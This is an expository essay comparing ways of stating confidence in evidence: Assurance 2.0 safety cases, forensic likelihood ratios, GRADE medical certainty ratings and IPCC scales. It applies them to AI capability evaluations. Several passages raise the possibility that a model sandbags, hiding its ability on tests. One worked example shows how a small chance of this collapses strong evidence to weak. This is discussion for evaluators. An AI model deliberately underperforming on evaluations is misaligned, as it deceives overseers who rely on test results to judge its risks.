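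Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter way to build safety cases. A case in their framework is a tree with a claim at the top, such as "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Narrower claims sit beneath it, and the bottom level is evidence, meaning records of tests, reviews and other observations. An argument at each step explains why the claim above follows from what lies below. Bloomfield and Rushby want the narrower claims to guarantee the broader one, whereas in many safety cases they only need to suggest it. This often requires an added premise, called a side-claim. For example, an argument that deals with hazards one by one needs a side-claim that the list of hazards is complete.

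Evidence enters the tree in two steps, which *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls "something measured" and "something useful". For example, evaluators might measure that a model solved none of forty hacking tasks, then infer the useful claim that it couldn't carry out such an attack unaided. That inference may fail if elicitation was poor, the model sandbagged or the tasks were unrepresentative. Once reviewers judge the evidence for a useful claim to be good enough, the rest of the argument treats the claim as true.

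To decide what is good enough, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, which are formulas for how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. They call this support the "weight" of the evidence, in a sense close to strength. One of the measures is Good's, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Another, which they credit to Keynes but which is not his "weight", compares the claim's probability before and after the evidence:

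Keynes(C, E) = log [P(C | E) / P(C)]

If an assessor's confidence in a claim rises from 50 to 90 per cent, this measure is 0.26 (using base-10 logarithms), which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm. In such cases they suggest trying a second measure, because each one makes the assessor think about different probabilities. Good's measure requires an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, a question that people building a safety case may prefer not to ask.

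The measures can rank evidence differently even when it is strong, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect them to agree in that case. Evidence that raises the probability of a claim from 90 to 99 per cent scores only 0.04 on Keynes's measure, compared with 0.26 for a rise from 50 to 90. On Good's measure, it scores 1.04, compared with 0.95. Keynes's measure can never exceed 0.05 for a claim that starts at 90 per cent, even if the evidence amounts to proof. It is therefore a poor guide to strength when developers were already fairly sure that their model was safe.

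A large gain in the strength of evidence can barely change the final probability. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, model a program that passes its tests, allowing for mistakes in the specification and in the procedure that marks the tests. With their invented inputs, a correct program passes 98.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 33 per cent, so the ratio of the two pass rates is only about 3. If the developers first confirm that the specification is easy to test against, an incorrect program passes only 13 per cent of the time, and the ratio rises to about 7.5. But the probability that a passing program is correct rises only from 99.5 to 99.85 per cent, because the inputs made it about 99 per cent likely to be correct before testing.

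### The value of a second, different source

Confirmation measures also help evaluators choose what to test next. If E₁ is the evidence already in hand and E₂ is a possible addition, Bloomfield and Rushby derive from the rules of probability that

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the new evidence raises the probability of the claim. It is largest when E₂ would be surprising given E₁ alone but not if the claim is also true. After a program has passed many tests, another pass is unsurprising, so Bloomfield and Rushby would look instead for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the program's code without running it.

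In the earlier example, an evaluator who starts at even odds and then sees three low scores should put the probability of a fourth at 92 per cent on the same kind of test and 81 per cent on a test without the shared flaw. The gap is much wider if the model does have the capability. The three low scores then almost certainly came from the flaw, so the probability of another low score is 99 per cent on the same kind of test but only 10 per cent on a test without the flaw. When choosing a second source, it therefore helps to ask what it would probably show if the first were wrong.

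Two nominally separate sources may share a flaw. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) consider a company that watches for new kinds of cyberattack both in criminals' online chat groups and in threat reports shared between firms. How much the second source adds depends on how many attacks appear in one source but not the other, which the paper leaves to expert judgement.

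### Three ways to attack a conclusion

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of an argument, and Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds. An argument might use low test scores to support the claim that a model cannot break into networks unaided.

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. Another team might get the model to complete such an attack.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The marking software might have recorded some successes as failures.
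- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The scores might be accurate, but the testers gave the model none of the tools that an attacker would have.

A rebutting defeater is new evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1, which may reverse the direction of the evidence as a whole. Undermining and undercutting defeaters move the original evidence's ratio closer to 1, which weakens that evidence but gives no reason to think that the model can break into networks. If a reviewer writes only that the finding "is in doubt", readers cannot tell whether the model may be dangerous or the test was merely uninformative.

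The same fact can play more than one of these roles. In a fictional safety case that Barrett and colleagues use, a company has successfully rehearsed taking its model offline, and a side-claim is that the rehearsal was realistic. Evidence that managers would ignore the procedure under pressure rebuts the side-claim and also undercuts the inference from the rehearsal to a real emergency.

Counting defeaters, or doubts about an argument, is a crude way to measure progress. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a "Baconian probability", written *x*|*y*, where *x* is the number of defeaters reviewers have resolved and *y* is the number they have raised. Despite the name, it isn't a probability, and the paper notes that the method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater should add. A score of 7|8 doesn't show whether the remaining defeater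 is trivial or makes the argument worthless.

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether resolving a defeater should only restore the earlier confidence or raise it further. The three-test example suggests that the answer depends on whether the evaluator had already allowed for the doubt. An evaluator who had allowed for a 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw should raise the ratio from 7.5 to 729 after ruling it out. If the evaluator had never considered the flaw, the ratio was already 729, and ruling out the flaw justifies that figure but doesn't raise it.

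### Conflicting evidence and missing evidence

A rebutting defeater and a complete lack of evidence can both leave a claim at about 50 per cent. Suppose two tests each give the right answer 99 times in 100, and one indicates that the model has a capability while the other indicates that it doesn't. Their likelihood ratios, 99 and 1/99, cancel, so an evaluator who began at 50 per cent ends at 50 per cent, the same as a colleague who ran no tests.

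The colleague, though, still needs to run a test. The evaluator has already run two good ones, which should disagree only about 2 per cent of the time if both are working, so their disagreement suggests a problem. If she had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that one of the tests was broken and giving random answers, she should now put that chance at about 74 per cent. Or the claim may be too vague, and the model may have the capability in one setting but not in the other. In either case, she will probably learn more by finding out why the tests disagree than by running a third.

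Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, show conflicting and missing evidence in a small argument meant to convince a father that a student called Tim is a safe driver. One claim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial mentions a minor one that the authorities never recorded. Someone should ask about the accident to resolve the conflict. The argument also lacks evidence about the condition of Tim's car, which someone should inspect.

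Some formal systems distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence. In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor can divide belief between "the model has the capability", "the model lacks it" and "it could be either". With no evidence, all the belief goes to "it could be either". With evenly balanced evidence, half goes to each definite answer. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory may suit the assessment of evidence but fits the logical part of an argument badly, and they point out that researchers dispute its main rule for combining sources. In their own framework, developers must resolve conflicts before they finish the case, so the final argument contains only positive evidence. This makes the argument easier to check, but a reader who receives it without the record of defeaters won't know there was a conflict.

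### Attempts to calculate confidence in a whole argument

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify part of an AI safety case. They expanded a published template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The part they chose claims that the company would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff then revise the safety case within five days, and the company shuts the model down within one more day. Each narrower claim needs evidence and a side-claim, and a final side-claim connects the three, which makes seven parts in all.

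Assurance 2.0 then offered two ways to combine the parts. In the product method, the assessor multiplies their probabilities. In the sum-of-doubts method, the assessor subtracts each probability from 1 to get a doubt, then subtracts the sum of the doubts from 1. With illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three narrower claims given their evidence, and further doubts about the side-claims, the product method gave about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave 0 because the doubts added up to more than 1.

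Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent for the whole. If all seven parts have the same probability *p*, the two methods require

- product: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9927
- sum of doubts: 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.9929

Each part therefore needs a probability of about 99.3 per cent, and these parts are only a fragment of a much larger case. Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Raising a part from 50 per cent to that level takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 140. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the tests share a flaw, the ratio cannot exceed 10, however many similar tests are added.

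They also explain why the results may be too low. Both methods treat every part as necessary, so adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, and a more thorough case tends to score worse than a careless one. Neither method allows two claims to support the same conclusion as alternatives. The calculations also ignore connections between the parts, such as a shared budget or shared staff. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product method requires it. The sum-of-doubts method gives a valid lower limit however the parts are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby state in their later report.

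Wrongly treating results as independent can cause errors in opposite directions. When several tests support the same claim, ignoring a flaw they share makes the evaluator too confident. When every part of an argument must hold, and shared causes make the parts succeed or fail together, multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives too low a probability that the whole argument holds.

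According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warned that the absolute numbers mean little, because assessors can't estimate the individual probabilities reliably and even small doubts add up in a large argument. They recommended using the numbers only to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most. Practitioners are even more sceptical. Of 19 interviewed about safety cases, 13 had negative views of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

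In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either method for general use and instead proposed a set of rules for different relationships between claims. The table applies these rules to three narrower claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the three claims support the broader one | Rule | Confidence in the broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their dependence is unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 0.55 |
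| All are necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities (0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| They largely repeat one another | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each gives independent grounds for the same claim | Product of the doubts | 0.997 |

Most of the spread in the table comes from how the claims fit together, so a confidence figure means little to a reader who doesn't know which rule produced it. Bloomfield and Rushby also reworked the seven-day example. Its three claims form a sequence, and the probability of each already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying them is correct and gives about 22 per cent before the final side-claim. That figure is low because Barrett and colleagues chose low probabilities as an illustration.

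The last rule in the table needs the most care. Bloomfield and Rushby measure confidence in evidence as the probability of the claim given that evidence, which includes the assessor's prior belief. If a claim starts at 90 per cent and two worthless tests leave it there, multiplying the two doubts of 10 per cent gives 99 per cent confidence without any evidence. Their earlier check with confirmation measures should remove worthless tests, but multiplying the doubts from two good tests would still count the prior belief twice. Multiplying likelihood ratios counts it only once. Neither calculation accounts for a flaw the tests share. If three low scores each justify 90 per cent confidence on their own, multiplying the doubts gives 99.9 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of one common fault, the true figure is 88 per cent.

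## Rating the evidence itself in forensic science and medicine

Forensic scientists leave prior beliefs out of their reports so that those beliefs aren't counted twice. A footwear examiner reports how much more probable her findings are if the defendant's shoe made a mark than if some other shoe did, rather than how likely it is that the defendant's shoe made it. The judge or jury then weighs her report with the other evidence. Medical reviewers instead rate how certain they are about a treatment's effect on a four-step scale, and they keep that rating separate from the size of the effect and from their advice to doctors.

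### What a forensic expert reports

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes set out the method in its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). The network wants nearly sixty laboratories to adopt it, according to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), and the Institute had been using it since 2010.

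The expert starts from two propositions that cannot both be true, usually the prosecution's account and the defence's. Before she examines anything, she lists the findings she might make and writes down how probable each would be under each proposition. After the examination, she takes the two probabilities for what she found and divides one by the other to get the likelihood ratio. If there is no alternative proposition, ENFSI tells her to state that she cannot assess the value of the findings.

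Fixing the propositions in advance prevents the expert from choosing an easier question once she has the results. In one of ENFSI's examples, the prosecution claims that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window. The expert expects to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes, but she finds only two, both matching the same pane. If she then asked only whether the two fragments came from that pane, the answer might look bad for the suspect, but it would leave out the more important fact that most of the expected glass is missing.

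The propositions must also address what the court needs to know. Suppose a suspect has a woman's DNA on his fingers. She alleges a sexual assault, and he says they had ordinary social contact. Comparing the DNA profiles may give an enormous likelihood ratio for the undisputed proposition that the DNA is hers. The dispute is about how it got there, and the expert may have very little data on that. ENFSI regards it as inappropriate to answer the easier question instead, because the court could take the enormous ratio as evidence of assault.

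The probabilities should come from published data where these exist. Otherwise, an expert may rely on experience, but she must give a number between 0 and 1 rather than a word such as "rare", and record her reasons so that others can check them. The conclusion in the report can be the ratio itself, a phrase from a verbal scale, or both. The table shows ENFSI's illustrative scale beside a newer one for England and Wales, from the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026).

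| Likelihood ratio | Decibans | 2015 scale: support for the first proposition | 2015 scale: the findings are ... | 2026 scale: the findings are ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None for either proposition | No help with the issue | No more probable (up to 3) |
| 2–10 | 3–10 | Weak | Slightly more probable | Slightly more probable (from 3) |
| 10–100 | 10–20 | Moderate | More probable | More probable |
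| 100–1,000 | 20–30 | Moderately strong | Appreciably more probable | Much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | 30–40 | Strong | Much more probable | Very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | 40–60 | Very strong | Far more probable | No wording |
| Over 1,000,000 | Over 60 | Extremely strong | Exceedingly more probable | No wording |

When the ratio is below 1, the expert looks up its inverse on the same scale and reports the matching phrase as support for the other proposition. The expert always derives the phrase from the ratio, and the Regulator forbids working backwards from a phrase to a number. As the table shows, one reason is that "much more probable" means a ratio in the hundreds on one scale and in the thousands on the other. SWGDAM, a group that writes guidelines for DNA laboratories in the United States, describes verbal scales as conventions settled by consensus, so a reader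 needs the scale to know what a phrase means.

ENFSI warns that readers may take "weak support for the first proposition" as support for the alternative, although it means that the findings favour the first proposition. Some readers make this mistake in experiments. An expert who sees that danger has to add an explanation.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The more serious misreading is to treat the likelihood ratio as the odds that the suspect is the source of the evidence. Suppose one man in 1,000 has shoes that would leave a certain mark, and the suspect is one of them. The findings are 1,000 times more probable if he left the mark than if a randomly chosen man did, but that does not make him 1,000 times more likely to have left it than not. If 50,000 men could have been at the scene and nothing else distinguishes him from the rest, about 50 others have matching shoes, so the probability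 that he left the mark is about 1 in 51, or 2 per cent.

Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy, and statisticians call it transposing the conditional. To help experts avoid it, the Regulator offers a model paragraph that explains how the expert assessed the level of support. It adds that this level of support doesn't make one proposition more likely than the other, and leaves that wider question to people who have all the evidence.

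A ratio can also overstate the evidence by omitting a source of error. DNA laboratories sometimes report the probability that an unrelated person would match by coincidence, and ENFSI notes that this figure excludes the chance of a laboratory error that falsely links someone to the trace. If a coincidental match has a probability of one in a billion but such errors happen once in 10,000 cases, the true ratio is about 10,000 rather than a billion. The error rate limits how strong the evidence can be, just as a flaw shared by several AI tests does.

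### The shoeprint in R v T

The best-known legal challenge to the method was *R v T*, a 2010 English appeal against a murder conviction that rested partly on shoeprints. In *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) explain how the expert concluded that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for T's trainers having made the marks. In his laboratory's database, 20 per cent of shoes had the same sole pattern, which gave a ratio of 1/0.2, or 5. He assumed that about half of such trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. He also assigned ratios for size and damage, and multiplied all four to get roughly 100. That was at the top of the band for "moderate support", so a slightly higher figure would have changed the wording to "moderately strong".

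None of this arithmetic appeared in his report or in his evidence at the trial. Under cross-examination he gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole pattern over ten years, 3 per cent of them in T's size, while shops had sold some 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods don't match, but these figures give a ratio of about 380 for the pattern alone, compared with 5 from the database. With size included, the ratio is over 12,000, which is "very strong support" on ENFSI's scale. The jury heard both the mild phrase and the more incriminating sales figures, but nobody explained how they were related.

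The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. It held that an expert must disclose how he reached his conclusion, and that the data on footwear were too unreliable for this kind of calculation. It also said that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. It considered the statement that the shoe "could have made" the mark more precise than "moderate support", and preferred it.

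Redmayne and colleagues welcome the demand for disclosure but reject most of the rest. The phrase "could have made" conveys at most the direction of the evidence, not its strength. Jurors may assume that the prosecution would not mention a match unless it mattered, and so take the phrase to mean "probably made". They cite the case of Barry George, in which an expert had found a particle of gunshot residue in the defendant's pocket. It later emerged that the particle was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, yet an expert could truthfully have testified that the particle "could have come" from the shooting.

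They also defend the database against the court's objection that it held only 8,122 shoes in a country that buys 42 million pairs a year. They argue that how well a sample represents the right population matters more than the fraction it covers. A collection of suspects' shoes may be a better guide to who else could have left a crime-scene mark than national sales, which include shoes bought by people unlikely to leave one, such as middle-aged lecturers. The data also only had to be good enough for a cautious conclusion of moderate support.

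This defence of the method seems right, but the court had good reason to complain about its use, because a ratio makes an expert's reasoning easier to check only if she discloses the ratio. *R v T* is a precedent only for footwear evidence. In a 2013 judgment published by The National Archives, the same court confirmed that experts may give opinions on the strength of evidence without reliable statistics if they have another sufficiently reliable basis.

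The Regulator's 2026 guidance does more to address the court's concern because it makes the form of the conclusion depend on the quality of the data.

- With a large, relevant set of data, the expert reports a number, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more.
- With limited data that another expert could inspect, she gives an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", together with the verbal phrase.
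- With only her experience, she uses the phrase alone and warns that other experts are likely to differ.

If she combines several kinds of data, the least precise kind determines the form. The Regulator also expects each report to include an assessment of whether the range of likely expert opinion is narrow, medium or broad. A reader therefore learns something about the amount and quality of the data as well as the strength of the evidence.

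### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at NIST, make a more basic objection in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. They accept that a person who reasons by Bayes' rule should multiply her own initial odds by her own likelihood ratio, but they deny that the rule lets her use somebody else's ratio instead. The theory describes how one person should keep her beliefs consistent and does not cover adopting an expert's.

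The difference matters because a ratio depends on many personal choices. The expert must decide how much weight to give each possibility covered by a proposition such as "some other shoe made the mark", and must also choose a statistical model. Lund and Iyer take a textbook case in which an examiner compares the refractive index of ten glass fragments from a broken window with that of five fragments from a suspect. They use measurements from 2,269 windows to judge how much windows differ from one another, and 49 measurements from a single window to judge how much one pane varies. Many curves fit these data acceptably, and the choice of curve substantially changes the ratio.

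In their other example, they simulated 10,000 fingers and had a program score the similarity of 10,000 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. No pair from different fingers scored above 36, so for a score of 37 the data give a lower limit for the likelihood ratio but no upper limit. Any single figure that an expert reports for a match this strong must come largely from her model.

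Lund and Iyer want experts to state their criteria for a reasonable model, calculate the likelihood ratio under many models that meet them, and publish the range. Experts would repeat this with stricter and looser assumptions so that readers can see which assumptions the result depends on. Lund and Iyer call the arrangement of assumptions a lattice and the resulting set of ranges an uncertainty pyramid.

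Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call this a straw man. They agree that decision-makers must form their own ratio, and they know of nobody who has recommended otherwise. In court, the expert explains her ratio, the other side cross-examines her, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it. They add that the expert's ratio can't deviate from a "true" ratio, since none exists and a ratio describes what somebody knows. They also argue that trying out different models tests only a small part of the judgement involved, and they fear that experts without good data will take the criticism as permission to abandon logic. They argue that even an expert with a purely qualitative opinion should ask how probable the findings are under each proposition.

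That last argument is persuasive, and the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. But Gittelson and colleagues also claim that Lund and Iyer are proposing what experts already do, which is hard to square with *R v T*, where the calculation stayed hidden until after the conviction. Their reply also relies on cross-examination. A reader who can't question a report's author needs a published range much more.

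*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations of Forensic Expert Opinions* (2024) develops an approach in which readers can form their own likelihood ratio by treating the expert's opinion as the evidence. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of 1,000. In past trials where the truth was known, she gave an opinion that strong in 80 per cent of cases where the proposition was true and in 0.8 per cent where it was false. The reader's ratio is then 80/0.8, or 100, whatever the expert believes. Forensic researchers also use known cases to check a whole method, with a score called the log likelihood ratio cost. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (2024) explains that the score measures both the calibration of a method's ratios and how well they separate true propositions from false ones. Both checks require many cases with known answers.

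### How GRADE rates certainty

Medicine has far more studies to draw on, but they vary widely in quality, and few reviewers would try to reduce them to one likelihood ratio. Many organisations, including the World Health Organization, instead use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each outcome, such as deaths or strokes, GRADE users collect all the relevant studies and rate their certainty in the estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low. They can have high certainty about a treatment's effect on strokes and very low certainty about its effect on a rare side effect.

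The starting level depends on the kind of study. Randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, start at high. Observational studies, which compare patients who happened to receive different treatments, normally start at low, because the groups may have differed to begin with. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating, each usually by one or two levels.

| Reason | What the reviewers ask |
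|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Could flaws in the studies, such as patients knowing which treatment they had, have distorted the results? |
| Inconsistency | Do the studies disagree in ways that nobody can explain? |
| Indirectness | Do the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question? |
| Imprecision | Is the estimate too uncertain to support the claim? |
| Publication bias | Are studies with disappointing results likely to be missing? |

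Reviewers can rate up the certainty of evidence for any of three reasons, which apply mostly to observational studies. The effect may be large, typically at least a doubling or halving of the risk. Higher doses may produce larger effects. The remaining biases may work against the result, so that the true effect is probably even larger than it looks. Certainty therefore depends partly on the size of the effect, since a very large effect is hard to explain by bias alone.

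The strength of a recommendation is a separate judgement from the certainty of the evidence. A panel calls a recommendation strong or weak after considering that certainty, the balance of benefits and harms, the costs, and what patients value. A panel that is highly certain a drug slightly relieves a symptom may still recommend it only weakly if the drug is expensive and unpleasant to take.

### Certain of what?

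For years GRADE's users described high certainty as confidence that the true effect was close to the estimate, without specifying how close. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz et al., 2017) redefined high certainty as confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a chosen threshold or within a chosen range.

Suppose trials find that a drug prevents 20 heart attacks per 1,000 patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 35. The whole interval lies above zero, so there is no reason to rate down for imprecision if the claim is that the drug prevents any heart attacks. But if patients would take the drug only for a benefit of at least 10 per 1,000, the claim becomes that the benefit is at least 10. The interval crosses that threshold, and certainty drops to moderate. The data are the same in both cases, so "moderate certainty"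 means little to a reader who doesn't know the threshold.

A reviewer can also be highly certain that a treatment makes no important difference. Trials showing that a drug's effect lies between 1 fewer and 2 more heart attacks per 1,000 people would justify high certainty that the drug isn't worth taking.

Official guidance on GRADE grew to dozens of papers, and many users found it hard to apply. In 2025 Guyatt and colleagues published a simplified version, *Core GRADE*, as seven articles in the *BMJ*. It keeps the four levels and the reasons for moving between them. Users choose as their threshold either no effect or the smallest effect that patients would consider important. They then rate the claim that the true effect lies on the same side of the threshold as the estimate, and lower the rating for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses the threshold.

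A GRADE level resembles a probability of the claim more than a likelihood ratio, because it describes how sure the reviewers are after seeing the evidence. But GRADE has no step where reviewers state their prior beliefs, and its levels don't correspond to fixed numbers. A reviewer who expected the drug to work could be slightly more lenient on each of the five questions, and nobody could tell from the result.

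### Words for certainty and words for effect

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso et al., 2020) gives standard sentences for reporting results, in which some words express the certainty of the evidence and others express the size of the effect.

| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The drug results in a large reduction in strokes | The drug reduces strokes slightly | The drug results in little to no difference in strokes |
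| Moderate | The drug probably results in a large reduction in strokes | The drug probably reduces strokes slightly | The drug probably results in little to no difference in strokes |
| Low | The drug may result in a large reduction in strokes | The drug may reduce strokes slightly | The drug may result in little to no difference in strokes |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the drug on strokes | Same sentence | Same sentence |

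"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". At very low certainty, writers can also give the direction and add that the evidence is very uncertain. The scheme prevents a common confusion between "the drug may reduce strokes slightly" and "the drug reduces strokes slightly". Both describe a small effect, but the first is based on weak evidence and the second on good evidence. The scheme also separates "little to no difference", which is a finding, from "very uncertain", which means that the studies have established almost nothing.

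### Do raters agree, and are they right?

In an early pilot by the GRADE group, Atkins and colleagues (2005) asked 17 people to judge the evidence on twelve questions. Agreement on the quality of the evidence varied widely, from 0 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Mustafa and colleagues (2013) later tested whether GRADE improves on an overall impression. They gave 25 trained raters the evidence on 16 outcomes. The raters recorded a general impression before applying GRADE.

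| Raters | Reliability of a general impression | Reliability with GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 research-methods students | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| 15 members of the GRADE group | 0.27 | 0.72 |

The students did about as well as the experts, which suggests that the checklist produced much of the improvement. Having pairs of raters discuss their ratings and agree on one did not improve reliability further. But these raters had training and fairly orderly evidence. Berkman and colleagues (2013) tested a close relative of GRADE on experienced reviewers and found that overall grades could differ greatly when the evidence was complex and the reviewers couldn't combine the studies statistically.

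Raters can agree on a grade and still be wrong. Gartlehner and colleagues (2015) tested whether grades from the same variant of GRADE predicted which estimates would hold up as more studies appeared. They took questions that now have high-certainty answers and had reviewers grade the evidence as it would have looked with fewer studies. Estimates with high grades held up less often than researchers expected, and those with low grades held up more often. The grades predicted poorly, scoring between 0.56 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the test covered only questions that researchers eventually answered well, which may have made low-graded estimates hold up more often. GRADE seems better established as a way to make reviewers explain their doubts than as a way to predict which findings will last.

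### One AI finding under both systems

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model can break into company networks unaided. They have forty tasks and decide in advance that a true success rate of 20 per cent would count as having the ability. A reference model known to have the ability solves 35 per cent of the tasks, and an older model known to lack it solves 5 per cent. The new model solves two of the forty.

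A forensic expert would compare the proposition that the new model performs like the older one with the proposition that it performs like the capable one. If the tasks are independent, the likelihood ratio is

(0.05/0.35)² × (0.95/0.65)³⁸ ≈ 37,000

which is "very strong support" for the first proposition. Now suppose there is one chance in ten that a capable model would hide its ability and score like the older one. The ratio falls to just under 10, which is "weak support". The result has moved through four bands of the scale because of a single assumption that nobody has measured. Lund and Iyer would have the evaluators publish both figures, and for a document that executives read without cross-examining anyone, that seems the right choice.

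Evaluators can adopt several forensic habits without collecting new data. Before running a test, they can state both propositions and write down the scores they expect under each. They can also keep the propositions at the level the evidence supports. The figure of 37,000 concerns performance on forty tasks, and printing it under a headline about real companies' networks would repeat the mistake made with the DNA on the suspect's fingers.

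The probabilities are harder to estimate. The laboratory in *R v T* had data on 8,122 shoes, and the court thought that too few. The evaluators have only one model known to have the ability and one known to lack it, so they don't know how much capable models vary. Under the Regulator's rules, they could hardly justify reporting anything more precise than an order of magnitude, and perhaps only a verbal description with a warning.

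The estimated success rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent Wilson interval from about 1 to 17 per cent. The whole interval lies below the 20 per cent threshold, so evaluators applying GRADE have no reason to rate down for imprecision. They rate down one level for risk of bias, because the model may have hidden ability, and another for indirectness, because the tasks are simpler than a defended network. They can't judge inconsistency from a single set of tasks, and a reader might worry about publication bias if the developer chose which tests to report.

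These questions apply to AI evaluations almost unchanged. So does one reason for rating evidence up, which is that the bias worked against the result, as when a model scores high despite a poor setup.

The starting level does not transfer to capability tests. Medical researchers have compared many randomised trials with observational studies of the same treatments, so they have some basis for starting the two at different levels. Nobody has made the same comparison between capability tests and what models later did in real use. An evaluator who starts at high certainty would rate this finding as low and write that the model "may" lack the ability, while one who starts at low would rate it very low and could write only that the evidence is very uncertain.

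## Stating probability and confidence separately in climate and intelligence reports

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts often publish both the probability of a claim and a confidence level, which rates how well founded the judgement is. A decision-maker can then see when a claim rated "likely" rests on little evidence.

The probability includes whatever the authors believed beforehand, and the confidence level mostly reflects the amount and quality of the evidence, so neither rating is a likelihood ratio. Researchers also disagree about how the two ratings fit together.

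### How climate scientists rate a finding

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 governments. Its authors follow rules that tie likelihood terms to ranges of probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines "likely" as 66 to 100 per cent, "very likely" as 90 to 100 and "virtually certain" as 99 to 100. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95 per cent is both likely and very likely, and authors should choose the more informative term.

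Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and no numbers. Authors derive it from two simpler ratings:

- Evidence is limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence that agree with one another usually count as robust.
- Agreement is low, medium or high.

More evidence and more agreement both tend to raise confidence, but no formula sets the level, and two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading confidence as a probability. In the IPCC's previous report, by contrast, "high confidence" had meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. One aim of the 2010 rules, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2010), was to distinguish the confidence and probability scales more clearly.

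An author team is supposed to start with the evidence and be only as precise as the evidence allows. Because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, members may first write down their own assessments privately. The team then rates the evidence and the level of agreement, and explains both ratings in the chapter in what the guidance calls a traceable account.

| What the team knows about a quantity | What it reports |
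|---|---|
| Very little, perhaps not even whether it is positive or negative | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its sign or its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible |
| A range | The likelihood of that range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an outcome | A likelihood term or a number |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including its extremes |

In the last two rows, confidence should be high or very high, and the team doesn't have to state it. A likelihood term without a confidence level is therefore supposed to signal a well-founded judgement, but a reader who doesn't know the convention could easily miss this. Teams can drop both ratings when the evidence is overwhelming. In the AFP interview *To counter climate denial, UN scientists must be 'clear' about human role*, IPCC chair Jim Skea cites an example from the last report, which called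 it "unequivocal" that humans are causing the climate change already visible.

### One finding: climate sensitivity

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2013 the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report judged that it was

- likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence)
- extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence)
- very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

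The team had three main lines of evidence: the warming measured since the nineteenth century, computer models of the climate, and traces of climates in the distant past. Together these supported a range, so the team could give that range a likelihood of at least 66 per cent. The lines of evidence did not agree on a central value, so the team could not offer a best estimate, as the report explained in a footnote.

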